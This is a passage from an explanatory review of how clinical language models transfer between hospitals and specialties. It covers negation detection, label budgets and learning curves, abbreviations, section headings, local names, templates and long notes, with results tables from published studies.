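| NegEx rules, unchanged | 62.3 | 82.1 | 71.3 | 95.3 |
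| Classifier trained on SHARP | 93.5 | 80.7 | 61.2 | 87.3 |
| Classifier trained on i2b2 | 74.7 | 93.6 | 71.9 | 95.4 |
| Classifier trained on MiPACQ | 72.9 | 82.6 | 73.6 | 59.3 |
| Classifier trained on NegEx test set | 58.6 | 81.1 | 70.6 | – |
| Classifier trained on the three other collections | 79.0 | 83.9 | 69.1 | 69.9 |

The rules' F1 fell from 95.3 on the Pittsburgh sentences of the NegEx test set to 62.3 on the SHARP test set. Label shift could account for part of this, because about 21% of the labelled phrases in NegEx were negated, against 4% in SHARP. If the rules had 95.3% precision and recall on NegEx and made errors at the same rates on SHARP, false alarms would make up a larger share of their positive calls, and F1 would drop to about 85. The other 23 points need another explanation, although the size of the fall is uncertain because the SHARP test set contains only 48 negated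 phrases.

Transfer between two datasets sometimes worked in only one direction. The classifier trained on i2b2 did as well on the NegEx test set as the NegEx rules did, but the classifier trained on the NegEx test set scored 12 points below the local classifier on i2b2. Adding more i2b2 training data kept raising scores on i2b2 until all of it was used, but scores on SHARP and MiPACQ levelled off after about 20% of the data.

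Combining collections could also lower scores. On the NegEx test set, training on i2b2 alone gave 95.4, but adding SHARP and MiPACQ reduced this to 69.9. This seems to contradict Khambete and colleagues, who found that mixed training helped. A likely reason is that Khambete's two annotators used the same definitions for all three specialties, while Wu's four collections came from separate projects with their own rules. For instance, the i2b2 annotators counted "afebrile" (without fever) as a negated finding, but the other projects did not, because it contains no separate negating word. A model that has learned one convention will score lower under the other even when it interprets the note correctly.

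Wu and colleagues examined phrase length, the types of medical concept and the surrounding words, and found that no single factor explained the losses. The strongest clues, such as a nearby "no", were much the same everywhere. The researchers concluded that a team still needs to label local examples or adapt the rules by hand to get good performance.

### Whether BERT solved the problem

Before BERT, Miller, Bethard and colleagues (2017) tried several ways of adapting a negation model with unlabelled target text in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Clinical Negation Detection*. The gains were modest, and the adapted model still performed much worse than a locally trained one. Pretrained models gave researchers a reason to revisit this conclusion.

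*Does BERT need domain adaptation for clinical negation detection?* (2020) compared BERT with domain adaptation methods on four clinical datasets. It also tested a version of BERT with an extra training objective that discouraged the model from learning to distinguish source text from target text. Ordinary BERT performed best on average. The paper concluded that BERT already learns very general representations of negation, so fine-tuning it on one collection does not make it overfit to that collection. However, a model with the best average can still fail on one dataset, and it may not be accurate enough to use even where it outperforms the alternatives.

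Miller, Laparra and Bethard (2021), in *Domain adaptation in practice*, found such a failure. They needed three classifiers to build timelines of patients' drugs: one to detect negation, one to place each event before, during or after the time of the note, and one to determine whether an event was starting, continuing or stopping. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on notes about colon cancer and compared it with support vector machines trained on the same notes.

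| Task and measure | Model | Colon cancer | Brain cancer | Pulmonary hypertension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, F1 | Support vector machine | .924 | .705 | .625 |
| Negation, F1 | RoBERTa | .950 | .833 | .583 |
| Time of event, accuracy | Support vector machine | .842 | .703 | .694 |
| Time of event, accuracy | RoBERTa | .874 | .757 | .542 |
| Starting or stopping, macro F1 | Support vector machine | .502 | .338 | .345 |
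| Starting or stopping, macro F1 | RoBERTa | .684 | .633 | .674 |

The brain cancer notes give the cleaner test of a change in specialty, because they came from the same institution as the colon cancer notes and the same annotators labelled them under the same guidelines. On negation, RoBERTa lost 12 points and the older classifier lost 22, so pretraining reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

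On the pulmonary hypertension notes, RoBERTa did worse than the older classifier at both negation and timing. These notes came from patients at a children's heart clinic and had a different annotator, so specialty, patient age and labelling habits may all have contributed. Yet RoBERTa lost only one point on the third task when it was moved to the same notes. A department therefore can't judge whether a model will transfer just by how different the specialties are, because transfer also depends on what the model has to extract.

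Errors also accumulated across the three tasks. RoBERTa got all three answers right for 86% of events in colon cancer notes, 73% in brain cancer notes and 45% in pulmonary hypertension notes. Further pretraining on unlabelled local notes raised the last figure only to 51%. A complete system would score lower, because it would also have to find the events, which the researchers supplied here.

Miller and colleagues pointed out that anyone who had only the two cancer collections would have picked RoBERTa for every task. The pulmonary hypertension labels showed that the older classifier was better at two of the tasks, but a department without labels could not have known this.

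Other work suggests that negation remained a weak point for BERT models. *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection* judged NegBERT, a BERT model for finding negation, unsuitable for radiology reports without further training. In *Text Mining of Adverse Events in Clinical Trials*, a BERT classifier flagged chest pain as an adverse event in a sentence that included "no chest pain or dyspnea". Its task was to find adverse events, so it had to learn about negation indirectly, as would many models a department might borrow.

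### Ultrasound and MRI reports on liver cancer

Tariq, Kallas and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer language space with similar domain adaptation*, studied transfer between ultrasound reports from Stanford and MRI reports from Emory University in Atlanta, all from liver cancer screening. The task was to classify each report as "benign" or "malignant", where "malignant" meant only that the radiologist had found something not definitely benign. The two collections shared 1,790 words, about a tenth of the vocabulary of each.

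The team trained a language model on one kind of report, continued its training on a second kind, and compared it with a model trained only on the second kind. They then trained a new classifier on top, using labelled reports of the second kind, so this part of the study tests pretraining rather than the reuse of a fine-tuned model.

However, the team also tested the classifiers on free-text reports from the same hospital without training them on new labels. The classifiers had learned only from reports that followed a structured template (or, for benign MRI cases, resembled one). The table shows F1 for malignant free-text reports. Word2vec is an older language model that gives each word the same numbers in every context.

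| Language model and classifier | MRI only | Ultrasound, then MRI | Ultrasound only | MRI, then ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec, random forest | .73 | .74 | .29 | .40 |
| Word2vec, neural network | .26 | .65 | .64 | .67 |
| BERT, random forest | .59 | .63 | .14 | .14 |

Starting from a model trained on reports of the other kind of scan helped in five of the six comparisons, but the test sets were small. The largest gain, from .26 to .65, came from finding about 13 of the 21 malignant MRI reports instead of 4. The rise from .29 to .40 on ultrasound came mostly from finding 3 of 11 malignant reports instead of 2. Tariq and colleagues reported overall F1 scores of up to .90 for MRI and .95 for ultrasound, but these averages mostly reflected performance on benign reports, which were much more common.

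The change from templates to free text had a larger effect than the choice of starting model. The neural network trained only on MRI scored .97 on malignant reports with a template and .26 on those without one, although the specialty, hospital and type of scan were the same. Nearly all the MRI reports with official scores were malignant, so the team had to select benign examples separately, from recent reports with a similar structure. If the match was imperfect, the network could have learned to associate the template's wording with malignancy and so tended to call free-text reports benign. This would help explain why it missed 17 of the 21 malignant free-text reports.

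## How many labelled notes a new department needs

The number of labelled notes a new department needs depends mostly on the task. A few hundred are often enough for a model that only has to find something the note states, such as whether the patient smokes. A model that has to predict something that hasn't happened yet, such as readmission, may not beat a simple risk score when trained on a few hundred notes, and its results keep improving beyond 10,000.

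Many teams give no reason for the amount of text they label. *Sample Size Considerations for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Majdik, Graham and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 93 papers that labelled text to train models to find names and terms. Only three justified the size of their training set, each by citing earlier work. Where teams counted clinical notes or reports, the totals ranged from 17 to 5,098. *Determinants of Training Corpus Size for Clinical Text Classification* (Chaturvedi, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) describes 200 to 500 documents as usual in clinical research and tests whether that is enough.

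### Learning curves

A learning curve plots a model's test score against the number of labelled examples in its training set. To draw one, a team trains the same model on random subsets of increasing size and scores each version on the same test notes. Small subsets differ a lot from one another, so careful teams train on several subsets of each size.

In many tasks the error falls roughly as a power of the number of labels, n:

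error(n) ≈ a + b·n^(−c)

Here a is the error that remains however many labels the team adds, b sets the size of the avoidable error, and c sets how fast it shrinks. If c is 0.5, halving the avoidable error takes four times as many labels.

Papers usually plot the number of labels on a logarithmic axis, where each step doubles the number or multiplies it by ten. *University of Turku in the BioNLP'11 Shared Task* points out that a straight line on such an axis means each equal gain takes exponentially more data. If going from 100 to 1,000 notes adds five points, the next five points take another 9,000 notes.

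A pretrained model needs fewer labelled notes to perform as well as one that starts with random weights. The randomly initialised model has to learn from the labels alone that "SOB" and "short of breath" mean the same thing, and what either phrase implies for the task. A pretrained model already represents phrases that occur in similar contexts with similar numbers, so a label on a note with one phrase also improves predictions for notes with the other. The gap narrows as labels increase, because the randomly initialised model learns more of this for itself, but it may not close. With all 362,259 labelled notes in the Lang1 experiments, Jiang and colleagues still found pretrained models 4.71% ahead of randomly initialised ones.

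### Curves for predicting readmission

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned NYUTron on 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 392,336 discharge notes, with five runs at each size, and scored it on the temporal test set. NYUTron reached an AUC of about 75% with 10,000 labelled notes, while a BERT network with random starting weights needed 100,000 to do the same. This tenfold difference is only a rough estimate because the sizes tested were mostly ten times apart.

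Pretraining on clinical text reduced the number of labelled notes needed, but models pretrained on books and Wikipedia, with or without biomedical articles, did about as well as the random network.

With 100 or 1,000 labelled notes, NYUTron's AUC was similar to that of a structured model that used each patient's length of stay, other illnesses, recent emergency visits, and whether the admission was an emergency. NYUTron outperformed it only with more labels. As the number of labelled notes increased from 10,000 to 392,336, NYUTron's AUC rose by 2.15%, compared with 0.63% for the structured model.

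Results with few labels also varied widely between runs. With 100 notes, the team reported variation of 4.26% to 9.56%, depending on the model, and with 1,000 notes it was still as high as 9.46% for some models. A department that fine-tunes once could therefore get a result well above or below the typical one, and it would need a large test set to find out which.

At 1,000 notes, NYUTron did better than GatorTron, whose clinical pretraining text came from University of Florida Health and MIMIC-III. This suggests that pretraining in the same health system helps when labels are scarce. But GatorTron is about three times as large, and a larger network may be harder to fine-tune on so few notes. The gap closed as labels increased, and with the full training set the two models scored 79.87% and 80.14%.

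The Lang1 study used 100 to 362,259 discharge notes to compare Lang1 with a general model of similar size that had continued pretraining on biomedical text. Lang1 was ahead however many notes were used, and its lead was largest, at 17.9 points, with 100 notes. That lead doesn't show that 100 notes are enough. If the biomedical model was only guessing with that few, Lang1's AUC would have been about 68%, whereas after full fine-tuning Lang1 scored at least 76.7% on every task in the study.

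Jiang and colleagues also found that models with lower perplexity on the task's text tended to do better after fine-tuning, especially with few labels. A department could use perplexity to choose a starting model before spending much time on labelling.

In *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024) plotted AUC against the number of notes for two hospitals separately. Their model, ClinicLLM, started from NYUTron's pretrained weights and predicted readmission from notes written at admission. AUC rose most steeply between 100 and 1,000 notes and improved more slowly after 10,000. One hospital's AUC stayed above the other's even with equal numbers of notes.

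The same study included two smaller hospitals. Fine-tuning on 4,502 local notes gave an AUC of 71.57% at one, while fine-tuning on 3,451 gave 57.21% at the other. The second hospital had a higher readmission rate (14.4% compared with 9.7%), so its training notes probably included slightly more positive cases, about 500 compared with 440. A model fine-tuned on a few thousand labelled notes, including hundreds of positive cases, can still perform close to chance.

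### What 100 labelled notes contain

At NYU Langone's readmission rate of about 11%, a random sample of 100 discharge notes would contain about 11 positive cases on average. About 95% of such samples would contain between 5 and 17.

Training on so few positives is difficult. With batches of four notes, about 63% of batches contain no positive case (0.89⁴ ≈ 0.63). The positives can also share features by chance. If 4 of the 11 readmitted patients had a broken hip and hardly any of the patients who weren't readmitted did, the model could learn that hip fractures predict readmission, whether or not that holds in the rest of the department.

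Choosing a threshold is even harder. Suppose the department trains on 80 notes and keeps 20 to choose the threshold. About two of those 20 will be positive, and with two positives, recall can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The NYUTron team chose its 7% threshold to keep recall above 80% on validation data. Here, that rule would require the model to find both positives, so the lower of two patients' scores would set the threshold for the whole department.

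Cross-validation would make better use of the labels. The department would train several models, each on all but a different part of the notes, and use each model to predict the notes it had not trained on. It could then use all 11 positives to set the threshold. But if the models found 9 of the 11, the recall of 82% would have a 95% interval of about 52% to 95%. The NYUTron team had about 49,000 validation notes with some 5,400 readmissions, enough to estimate recall to within about one percentage point.

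Olthof, van Ooijen and Cornelissen (2021), in *Deep Learning-Based Natural Language Processing in Radiology*, measured how a scarcity of positive reports affects a model's performance. They trained four kinds of network, including BERT, on sets of Dutch radiology reports with different numbers of positives and negatives. For reports on minor injuries, recall correlated with the share of positives in the training set (.74) but almost not at all with the set's size (.04). Precision and specificity (the share of negatives that a model identifies correctly) improved until the training set reached about 800 to 1,000 reports. The chest reports included only 283 positives for training, so the larger training sets were mostly negative, and the study can't fully separate the effects of size and balance. BERT was the least sensitive of the four networks to both size and balance.

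The table shows how many notes a department would have to label at random to collect 100 positives.

| Outcome or finding | Share positive | Positives in 100 notes | Notes for 100 positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, NYU Langone | 1.8–1.9% | about 2 | about 5,400 |
| Readmission, MIMIC-III | 6% | 6 | about 1,700 |
| Readmission, NYU Langone | 11% | 11 | about 900 |
| Insurance claim denied, NYU Langone | 12–14% | 12–14 | about 770 |
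| Lung infiltrate, Dutch chest reports | 16% | 16 | about 630 |
| Fracture or other injury needing referral, Dutch reports | 36% | 36 | about 280 |

About 15% of random samples of 100 notes would contain none from patients who died in hospital. Similarly, when Rahman and colleagues selected training notes by similarity, their strictest setting left no readmissions in the training set, so the model could not learn to recognise them.

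A department can instead choose notes to include more positives, for example by combining the notes of all readmitted patients with those of an equal number of others. This should raise recall, but the predicted risks will be too high. If 11% of patients are readmitted, the true base odds are 0.11/0.89, or about 0.12. Equal numbers raise them to 1, which makes all the predicted odds about eight times too large. The department would have to multiply the predicted odds by about 0.12 before converting them to risks.

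### Curves for extracting stated facts

Extraction should need fewer labels than prediction because the answer is mostly in the text. When one of Olthof's radiologists relabelled a sample of reports after more than a year, the two sets of labels agreed almost perfectly, with kappa scores of .98 for injuries and .92 for lung infiltrates (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Readmission is harder to judge from the text. When the NYUTron team asked six physicians to predict it from 20 discharge summaries, the median physician identified half of the patients who came back. Similarly, Lang1's reading comprehension improved as it processed more text during pretraining, but without labelled examples its predictions on the hospital tasks stayed close to chance or below.

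In *Pre-training A Neural Language Model Improves The Sample Efficiency*, Xu, Gil-Jardine and colleagues (2019) tested models in Bordeaux on the simple extraction task of deciding from an emergency note whether an injury had caused the visit. They used the design of GPT-2, an early next-word prediction model, but started from random weights because the published model had been trained mostly on English. They trained one version on labelled notes alone, and pretrained the other on 151,930 unlabelled notes from the same department before training it on labelled notes.

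With 600 labelled notes, the pretrained version reached an AUC of .949, and the version without pretraining needed 6,000 to match it. With 10,000 labelled notes, the pretrained version reached .970. The version without pretraining reached only .979 with 161,930. The team tested many more training-set sizes than the NYUTron researchers did, so this tenfold reduction in labels is a better estimate, though for an easier task.

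Two choices raised the scores above what a department should expect. The team took the labels from diagnosis codes and left out 37,411 visits whose codes did not clearly indicate injury or illness. It also kept the best AUC that each version reached on the test notes during training, while a department would have to decide when to stop training without using its test labels. These choices helped both versions, so they affect the scores more than the comparison between versions.

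Chaturvedi and colleagues used BERT, with its weights frozen, to turn MIMIC-III discharge notes into numbers. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict whether each note carried a particular diagnosis code. They repeated this for ten diagnoses and drew each training set ten times. For every diagnosis, training on 600 notes gave 95% of the accuracy that 10,000 notes gave, while 100 to 300 notes often gave less.

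The 95% figure slightly overstates the improvement, because guessing alone would give part of that accuracy. If guessing gives 50% and training on 10,000 notes gives 80%, then 95% of the final score is 76%, and going from 50% to 76% is 87% of the full improvement. All ten diagnoses were also common, with at least 6,326 records each, so a department that wants to find a rare disease can't assume that 600 random notes will be enough.

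The curves differed between diagnoses even though the notes and the method were the same. Accuracy was about .04 higher for every 100 additional words that clearly helped to identify the diagnosis, and about .02 lower for every 100 additional words that did not. These estimates come from only nine diagnoses, because the team excluded hypertension as an outlier. Still, they support the team's advice to cut notes down to the relevant passages, which may help more than labelling additional notes.

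Losch, Büscher and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs on Small Medical Datasets*, tested models with about as many labelled examples as most small projects have. They fine-tuned Llama 3, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters, to classify smoking status from English discharge summaries and to extract measurements from German heart MRI reports.

| Labelled documents | Smoking status, accuracy | MRI values, accuracy |
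|---|---|---|
| 0 | .327 | .825 |
| 53 | .413 | – |
| about 100 | .615 | .921 |
| about 200 | .856 | .859 |
| 300 | .885 | .986 |
| 398 | .913 | .987 |

On smoking status, the model was barely useful with 101 labels, since always answering "unknown" would score .606, but it was much better with 201. Part of this improvement may come from the training method, because the team went through each training set only once, so doubling the labels also doubled the training. A department with 100 labels could train on them several times.

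When the MRI results dipped at 200 labels, 13 of the 100 test answers lacked the required structure, compared with 2 at 100 labels and 1 at 300. The model was partly learning the answer format from the labels. The test sets had only about 100 documents each, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

Tasks with many categories need more labelled notes. Richter-Pechanski, Wiesenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical information extraction for Low-resource languages with Few-shot learning*, sorted paragraphs from German cardiology letters into nine sections, such as history and medication. Their best starting model was a German BERT further pretrained on letters from the same department. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with a fill-in-the-blank method, which adds a blank to each paragraph and trains the model to fill it with a word for the right section. The models trained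 this way then label more paragraphs to train a final classifier.

| Labelled paragraphs per section | Total | Ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy | Fill-in-the-blank, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 48.6% | 79.1% |
| 50 | 450 | 74.6% | 85.6% |
| 100 | 900 | 85.5% | 88.3% |
| 400 | 3,600 | 90.5% | 89.7% |
| All available | 39,583 | 96.7% | – |

The fill-in-the-blank method was 30 points better with 20 paragraphs per section, but its advantage had disappeared by 400. With 400, F1 was 97.5% for medication sections, which follow a fairly regular format, and 82.4% for history sections, which are mostly free prose.

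Collecting 20 examples of each section can require labelling far more paragraphs than that. Only about 1% of the paragraphs were salutations, so someone labelling paragraphs at random would have to go through about 2,000 to find 20 salutations.

For harder extraction tasks, 1,000 labels may not be enough for a model to do well. In *Small or Large?*, Gondara, Sayle and colleagues (2025) classified pathology reports from British Columbia into the six most common types of leukaemia. With 1,000 labelled reports, RoBERTa reached a macro F1 of .61 and GatorTron .78. Continued pretraining on a million unlabelled local reports raised these to .71 and .89. On an easier yes-or-no question with 40,000 labels, every fine-tuned model scored at least .95. The two tasks differed in both difficulty and number of labels, so the results can't show how much additional labels would have improved leukaemia classification.

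### What counts as little labelled data

For a common fact in plain wording, 200 to 600 labelled notes is a realistic budget, and fewer than 100 is a small number. The budget also depends on whether whole notes or single sentences are labelled. Majdik and colleagues trained models to find people and organisations in conflict-of-interest statements, and found that gains slowed after 439 to 527 sentences, depending on the model. This result shows that a few hundred sentences can be enough for a narrow task, although the statements were not clinical notes.

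When there are several categories, the rarest one the department cares about determines how many passages it needs to label. Judging by the Heidelberg letters, about 100 examples of each category is a reasonable first target, and collecting them may mean reading thousands of passages.

Labelling for detailed extraction also takes longer per note. *Toward Complete Structured Information Extraction from Radiology Reports Using Machine Learning* describes a training set of 120 reports in which researchers marked every piece of information. Each report took 30 to 45 minutes, so even this small set required 60 to 90 hours of work.

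A large general model can use a few labelled examples in its prompt, without further training. In *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026), one such model was 88.1% accurate at identifying reports that described change over time when it had no examples, 86.4% with four, 94.8% with eight and 93.0% with twelve. Adding more examples therefore did not reliably improve accuracy.

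Even 1,000 labelled notes are few for predicting events such as death or readmission, and 10,000 is a more realistic target for a model that has to beat a simple risk score. Hospitals already record these events, so the notes often don't need labelling by hand, but the number of patients limits how many labels a department can collect. A ward with 2,000 discharges a year would take five years to collect 10,000 labels, and by then the oldest notes might no longer resemble current ones.

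Such a ward may do better with labels from elsewhere. The Lang1 team tested readmission prediction on MIMIC-III after fine-tuning models on either about 37,000 notes from that database or the much larger New York training set. Lang1 did only 1.2% better with the local labels, and a general model of the same size did 2.5% better with the New York labels. But relying on this is risky. At the hospital where ClinicLLM performed worst, a model fine-tuned on 161,773 notes from all four hospitals scored 51.2%, six points below the one fine-tuned on 3,451 local notes.

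A department that has started labelling can test whether more labels are likely to help. It can fine-tune the model several times on random halves of its labels, then once on all of them, and score each version on the same held-out notes. If the version trained on all the labels beats the others by more than they differ from one another, further labelling will probably help. If the scores barely differ and are still too low, it makes more sense to look at the notes the model gets wrong before paying for more labels.

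## Failures from terminology and documentation habits

A transferred model may misread notes from a new department, even when the patients are similar and the illnesses are familiar, because the notes are written differently. Departments use different abbreviations and headings, as well as local names that outsiders don't know.

### Abbreviations

Harrigian and colleagues give an example of a note in which an eye patient will return for an injection "after vacation to MI". MI means Michigan here, but it is also the usual abbreviation for myocardial infarction, so the team's search pattern, which matched only the letters and not the words around them, recorded a heart attack. A language model does use the surrounding words, but it needs training on enough similar text to tell the two meanings apart.

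The eye study did not score abbreviations separately, but two of its 14 tasks tested whether a model could tell if a phrase found by the search patterns was a genuine mention of the condition or procedure. For macular edema, swelling in the retina, Clinical BERT scored a macro F1 of .56 after full fine-tuning, slightly below the .60 of a rule that gave each phrase its most common label. Continued pretraining on eye notes raised its score to .83 and ordinary BERT's from .55 to .81. The intervals were wide. On the other task, about retinal surgery, Clinical BERT scored .80 both before and after. Continued pretraining on local notes can therefore help a model reject false matches for some terms, but not all.

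A model can also learn where an abbreviation tends to appear without learning what it means. In an example from *BioMamba*, a general model was given an examination record to continue, in which "RRR" (regular rate and rhythm) described the heart. It also wrote "RRR" for the lungs and abdomen. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but such mistakes are easy to miss because the output still looks like a clinical note.

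### Unfamiliar words split into pieces

BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries. When a word is missing from it, the software takes the longest entry that matches the start of the word, then repeats this on what remains. If the vocabulary contained "retin", "op" and "athy" but not "retinopathy", the word would become three tokens.

When a term is split into pieces, the model still receives every letter, but it has to learn what the pieces mean together. Sometimes a piece helps, as when the "athy" in "retinopathy" suggests a disease because it also ends "neuropathy". An abbreviation such as NPDR, for non-proliferative diabetic retinopathy, may be split into single letters or pairs that suggest nothing. If the term was rare in pretraining, the model then has to learn it from the new department's notes.

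In the eye clinic, a local vocabulary helped a network trained only on local notes, but ordinary BERT, with its general vocabulary, did just as well after continued pretraining on the same notes. Enough local text therefore seems to make up for splitting specialist terms, so a department needn't reject a model just because it splits them.

### Section headings

The word "diabetes" refers to the patient's own condition under "Past medical history" but to a relative's under "Family history". Many systems therefore start by identifying the sections of a note. Zhou and Miller (2024), in *Generalizable clinical note section identification with large language models*, cite earlier classifiers with F1 scores as high as .90 at the hospital that supplied the training notes and as low as .6 at another.

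Part of the problem is that obstetricians may write the same kind of plan under "Assessment and Plan", "Impression and Plan" or "A/P". Notes also differ in which sections they contain, and a classifier can assign only the section labels it was trained on. One trained on discharge summaries has no label for the "overnight progress" section of a daily progress note.

Karacan, Di Eugenio and Thornton (2026), in *Bridging the Domain Divide*, measured the loss in obstetrics. They fine-tuned models on 2,002 MIMIC-III notes with labelled sections, then tested them on 100 obstetrics admission notes. The two collections used 64 headings in total and shared only 17. The team left the obstetrics-only headings out of the test for the fine-tuned models, so missing labels alone do not explain the drop in macro F1 shown in the table.

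| Model | MIMIC-III notes | Obstetrics notes |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | .68 | .39 |
| BERT with a layer that learns section order | .68 | .47 |
| GatorTron | .69 | .49 |
| BiomedBERT with a layer that learns section order | .69 | .50 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), no training on the task | .48 | .67 |

With sections weighted by their number of lines, BERT's precision barely changed, from .78 to .76, but its recall fell from .78 to .43. It probably made most of its mistakes by assigning labels outside the shared set, because confusing the shared sections with one another would have lowered precision too. Learning which section usually follows which made no difference to BERT on MIMIC-III but added eight points in obstetrics, so the order of sections may transfer better than their wording.

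The team gave Llama a list of the valid headings but no training examples. It still produced some headings that were not on the list, such as "health-maintenance", and the team used another model to replace these with the closest valid ones. This raised Llama's obstetrics score from .58 to .67. Even before this correction, Llama was significantly better than the best fine-tuned model in a note-by-note comparison. The comparison with the fine-tuned models is not exact, however, because Llama's list included the obstetrics-only headings.

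Zhou and Miller gave each model a more detailed prompt, with a definition of every section and examples of its headings. They asked the model to copy out the first and last words of each section it found, and a program then located those words in the note. With this approach, a department can change the list of sections by editing the prompt, whereas a conventional classifier would need new labelled notes.

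On 50 discharge summaries, GPT-4 reached an F1 of .77, while GPT-3.5 and the best open model, Tulu 2, reached .64. GPT-4 scored above .90 on 9 of the 27 section types, including social history and past medical history. It scored .10 on "Admitting physician", mostly because it gave that label to lines beginning "Dictated by", which the human annotators usually ignored. Some of its other errors were also disagreements about what a section covers.

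The .77 falls between the earlier .90 and .6, but the tests used different notes and scoring, so we can't tell from it how much of the loss the method recovered. The models needed no labelled training notes, but the researchers relied on some local knowledge, since they wrote their definitions after reading other notes from the same collection.

Labelled notes of a different type helped only in small numbers. Zhou and Miller trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on general questions and answers, then added labelled progress notes to the training. Its F1 on discharge summaries rose from .29 to .36 with 50 progress notes, but only to .30 with 500. Vicuna, a similar model already trained to follow instructions, fell from .42 to .26 after training on 500 progress notes. The researchers suspected overfitting, which makes sense if the additional notes taught the models to expect the sections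 of a progress note rather than those of a discharge summary.

A large set of labels from adult intensive care did not help much in neonatal intensive care either. In *Towards Multidisciplinary Summarization of Hospital Stays*, Karacan, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Llama models on more than 100,000 labelled sentences from adult notes. The smaller model then scored a macro F1 of .92 on other adult notes, and the larger one .93. On neonatal summaries, fine-tuning moved the smaller model's score from .53 to .52 and the larger one's from .52 to .59. The neonatal labels only partly overlapped with the adult ones, and included categories for feeding and physical therapy. The neonatal test had only 227 passages from three summaries, and the team found no statistically significant difference (p = .24).

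Differences in headings affect a model less when it only has to identify an illness. A sleep and neurology clinic in Bern often groups stroke patients' other illnesses in a section on risk factors, while another hospital might list each as a separate diagnosis. In *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models*, a model fine-tuned on the Bern records scored a macro F1 of .92 on Bern records and .88 on 250 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries.

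### Local names

A model can recognize a shelter's name as a sign of homelessness only if it has learned the name, usually from local notes. Removing identifying details before hospitals share their notes may also remove the name, in which case a model can't learn it by pretraining on the shared notes.

De-identification means finding identifying details so that software can remove or replace them. It shows which kinds of name a model can still recognise in records from a new setting. *SHIELD* (Posada, Datta and colleagues, 2026) trained the DeBERTa model on about 13,000 Stanford notes that a larger model had labelled, then tested it on 1,381 other Stanford notes, on Stanford radiology reports and on i2b2 2014, an older public collection from outside Stanford.

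Dates and phone numbers look much the same everywhere. On the radiology reports, the model found 94% of dates, 96% of record numbers and 99% of phone numbers. People's names also transferred fairly well. Recall for doctors' names was .90 on the Stanford notes and .85 on i2b2, and for patients' names it was .88 and .79. But recall for hospital names fell from .79 to .39 on i2b2, and to .02 on the radiology reports. The .02 figure exaggerates the problem, because the label that the team matched to "hospital" in those reports covered vendors, but the i2b2 figure does not have this flaw.

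In tests by Posada and colleagues, an older model trained only on radiology reports found 90% of hospital names in the Stanford notes and 87% in i2b2, more than DeBERTa found in either. Hospital names can therefore transfer, at least with the right training data, although the team concluded that they are hard to transfer in both directions. Place names were hard to find even without transfer. DeBERTa found 55% of them in the Stanford notes, and none of the four large general models the team tested found more than 66%.

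The older radiology model found no ages, places or web addresses in the Stanford notes because its training labels did not include those categories. More training on the same labels would not have fixed this. Differences in definition can have almost the same effect. Every model in the comparison scored near zero on ages in i2b2, which had different labelling rules for ages. A model can score well overall and still never find one category, so a department should check each category it needs.

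### Templates and copied text

Templates make a model's task easier in the department where it was trained. Radiology reports tend to put the same kind of detail in the same place, and a later version of the radiology model found nearly every doctor's name and record number in the type of report it was trained on. But a model may learn the template instead of the medical content. This may be why one of Tariq's liver cancer classifiers did well on malignant MRI reports that used a template but missed most of those that didn't.

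In *Natural Language Processing for Automated Classification of Cleft and Craniofacial Procedures*, the phrases in surgical notes that most influenced the model included "wish proceed" and "take operative", which don't indicate the type of operation. They look like remnants of stock sentences about consent and going to the operating room. If a surgeon uses a template containing these phrases mainly for one operation, they will predict that operation until the surgeon changes the template or the model is used elsewhere.

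Models trained on surgical notes can still transfer well between hospitals. In *Automating surgical procedure extraction for society of surgeons adult cardiac surgery registry*, a model trained at a main hospital did not perform significantly worse at other hospitals in the same health system, even though those hospitals did a different mix of heart operations and some of their surgeons worked only there. This is encouraging for hospital groups, but independent hospitals may differ more in how they write notes.

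Copied text can give outdated information too much weight. Suppose a doctor writes "possible pneumonia" on Monday and copies the note forward each day through Friday, although an X-ray ruled out pneumonia on Tuesday. A model that combines evidence across notes may count the suspicion five times and the X-ray result once. Copying can also hide a new finding in a page of old text. If copies end up in both the training and test sets, the model's test score will be too high.

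Counts of duplicates show only part of this copying. *Assessing the utility of deep neural networks* removed 95,096 duplicates from about 4.5 million notes on surgical patients, or 2.1%. Posada's team removed 13 exact duplicates from 1,394 notes, or 0.9%. Neither count would include a note that repeats most of the previous day's text and adds one new line.

### Long notes and the 512-token limit

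Posada's totals imply about 1.7 tokens per word, so a note reaches BERT's 512-token limit after roughly 300 words. The Stanford notes averaged 292 tokens and the radiology reports 209, but the i2b2 notes, mostly discharge summaries, averaged 1,073. A model that reads only the first 512 tokens would miss more than half of an average-length i2b2 note.

When a model cuts off the end of a long note, the information lost depends on how the department arranges its notes. A discharge summary often starts with the reason for admission and ends with medications and follow-up plans, so the cut may remove the details that matter most for predicting readmission. The loss would be smaller in a department that puts its conclusions first.

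One solution is to split long notes. *Predicting seizure recurrence after an initial seizure-like episode from routine clinical notes* used a model that accepts 4,096 tokens, and fewer than 5% of the study's 8.5 million children's hospital notes were longer. The study split those notes into pieces that overlapped by 512 tokens, so that a sentence cut off at the end of one piece would appear whole in the next.

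The scores for the pieces then have to become one score for the note. Bear Don’t Walk and colleagues used this formula, where n is the number of pieces:

score = (highest + mean × n/2) ÷ (1 + n/2)

Suppose one piece contains evidence and scores .90, while every other piece scores .05. A two-piece note gets .69, but a ten-piece note gets .26. The ten-piece note still ranks above a note with no evidence, which would get .05, but it falls below a threshold of .50. The model could therefore miss cases in a department with longer notes, even if it scores the evidence just as highly. Each piece held 128 tokens and the team set a limit of ten pieces, so evidence after the first 1,280 tokens could not affect the score.

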